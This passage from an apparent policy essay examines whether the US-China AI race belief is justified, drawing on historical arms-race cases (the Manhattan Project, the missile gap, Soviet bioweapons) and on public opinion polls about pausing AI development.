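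Companies with different interests draw different conclusions from the same contest. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which sells no chips, wants tighter export controls. Transformer also has a possible bias, which it discloses, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the institutions that shaped Biden's chip controls, so its money has supported people on more than one side.

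The belief about China may still be true. A locksmith who warns of burglars may be right, and he may know more about burglars than his customers do. A speaker's motives are a good reason to check a claim, but checking this one means looking at what Chinese developers do. It also helps to see whether the speaker gives something up. Amodei says that a Chinese lead would be dangerous and has delayed his own company's training anyway, which makes it harder to dismiss his fear as an excuse. A company that mentions China only when it faces regulation deserves less trust.

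In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the idea of an AI race, no matter who promotes it. They quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They think officials can say this because calling AI development a race lets them skip the cost-benefit analysis they would do for a drug or a power plant. They would still like America to lead, but they see a lead in AI as similar to one in any other competitive industry. They also argue that believing in a race can start one, by setting off the security dilemma described earlier, and that the belief gives developers who want to skip precautions an excuse.

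Arbel and Tokson's claim that a lead in AI cannot last is less convincing. They rightly say that AI knowledge leaks, whereas the makers of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and practical know-how. But the American lead in AI also rests partly on chips, and it has lasted despite the leaks. In May, Arbel and Tokson doubted that self-improving AI would produce a lasting advantage, but METR's autumn estimate of how much Anthropic's work had sped up makes that doubt harder to maintain.

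### The same belief in China

Chinese engineers and officials have their own version of the race argument, as Liu Shengyu's post and the September newspaper editorials showed. Americans fear that China will overtake them, while many Chinese fear that the United States will stop them from ever catching up.

Fudan University's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) reprints an August interview from the news site Guancha that describes nearly ten years of American policy as a campaign to contain Chinese industry. The interview lists the blacklisting of Huawei, Biden's technology controls, and reports that Trump's government had considered banning Chinese models.

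This belief has more direct evidence behind it than its American counterpart, since American officials say openly that they want to hold China back. That doesn't mean every American who asks for a slowdown is insincere. In a Guardian story summarised by the Greek site Enikos, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume.

Each country's rhetoric also weakens advocates of caution in the other. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. Their American counterparts face the same difficulty when a Chinese adviser says that development is paramount.

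### Three earlier rivals

Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, argue that mistaken fears of foreign technology have led the United States to rush to build weapons it didn't necessarily need. They borrow the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser for a build-up that poorly suits a country's real situation. Two cases support their argument, and another shows how trust can fail.

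In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could be split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and had already started a uranium project. But in 1942, the year the United States began the Manhattan Project, German officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept the project small. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

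The Allies learned most of this in November 1944, when an intelligence team found the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. The American project did not slow down. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when he heard that the Germans had given up, but his colleagues tested the first bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany had surrendered. The project had started because of the German threat, but by then it had other purposes, including the war with Japan.

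The evidence for the "missile gap" was weaker. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give higher figures than the Army and Navy. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed very few launch sites. In September 1961 American intelligence lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably about four. The United States had dozens, and it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

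The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical case for distrust. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons completely but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that hid a weapons programme and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

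In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. They damaged their credibility by also accusing the Soviet Union of spraying poison over South-East Asia. Matthew Meselson and other scientists identified this "yellow rain" as bee droppings. The biologist Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, when he defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

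Even this case involved a mistaken belief about a rival. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme there.

Three well-known cases are too few to show how often such fears are right, and historians remember mistakes because they are surprising. There is also a serious argument that American restraint would not have changed Soviet behaviour much. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, recalls that the strategist Albert Wohlstetter examined the nuclear build-up in detail in the 1970s and concluded that the United States had not started it. War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies prompted by analysts' concern that the action-reaction model, in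 which each side arms in response to the other, had led to bad American policy. An American who overestimates Chinese progress could therefore still be right that China will not respond to American restraint.

In all three cases, what outsiders could check mattered more than what they assumed. Governments could count missiles by satellite, but they couldn't see what a drug factory was fermenting. AI falls between the two. Large data centres are hard to hide and chip sales leave records, so a government can probably estimate how much compute a rival has, but not what the rival is doing with it. A treaty that limited training without inspections would have the same weakness as the 1972 convention.

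The Soviet case doesn't show that a country must match a rival that cheats. The United States had no offensive biological weapons after 1969 and relied on its nuclear weapons for deterrence, yet it lost much less than you would expect from the argument for racing. Amodei and Bessent think AI would be different because falling behind in it would weaken every other defence.

### What people say they want

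Surveys give a different picture from official statements. In September 2026 the polling company Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue because the benefits were large. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with Canada, France, Spain and the United States in between. Between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue. In the United States, 48% supported a pause and 31% wanted to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). But the wording combined two opinions, so someone who thought AI was dangerous but not yet good enough had no suitable answer.

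Other American polls also find that people want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The pollster's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Somewhat under half thought competing with China was very or extremely important.

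The answers change when a poll mentions rivals. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 American adults and found that most wanted AI to slow down, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. The country can do both only if it is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead, or if China slows down too. In the Politico poll, majorities in several countries said they could accept falling behind others if that made AI safer. But the Ukrainian site Irtafax reports that nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

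Chinese surveys show less interest in a pause than American ones, but the most direct Chinese survey dates from 2023, when the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing asked a Chinese sample about that year's open letter. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* reports that 27.4% supported pausing the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and another 5.65% supported a pause on all large AI models. In a separate American poll that year, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. More recent surveys cover attitudes to AI, not its speed. In a 47-country KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of American ones said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks.

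Even that difference may not show that people in China welcome AI more. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, connects it to the 1990s, when more than 24 million workers in China's state sector lost their jobs. People learned that adapting was the only permissible response to a change they couldn't stop. Someone who expects AI to take jobs and hurries to master it will look like an enthusiast in a survey, even if they would not have chosen the change.

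No survey seems to compare how many AI researchers in different countries want to slow down. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI professionals how soon anyone should build artificial general intelligence and found little consensus within or between professions, but did not compare countries. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees who knew Chinese researchers described widespread doubt that AI would rapidly improve itself, and a professor from China said companies there just wanted to make money from AI. People who don't expect runaway progress have less reason to race towards it or to slow down for fear of it.

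Opinions like these are weak evidence of what a company or government would do, because the people answering do not make the decision or bear the losses from it. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but their president refuses to slow it. In China, citizens cannot vote out a leader who ignores them. Researchers have more influence because companies need their work, but the companies whose researchers signed the July statement on pacing kept releasing models.
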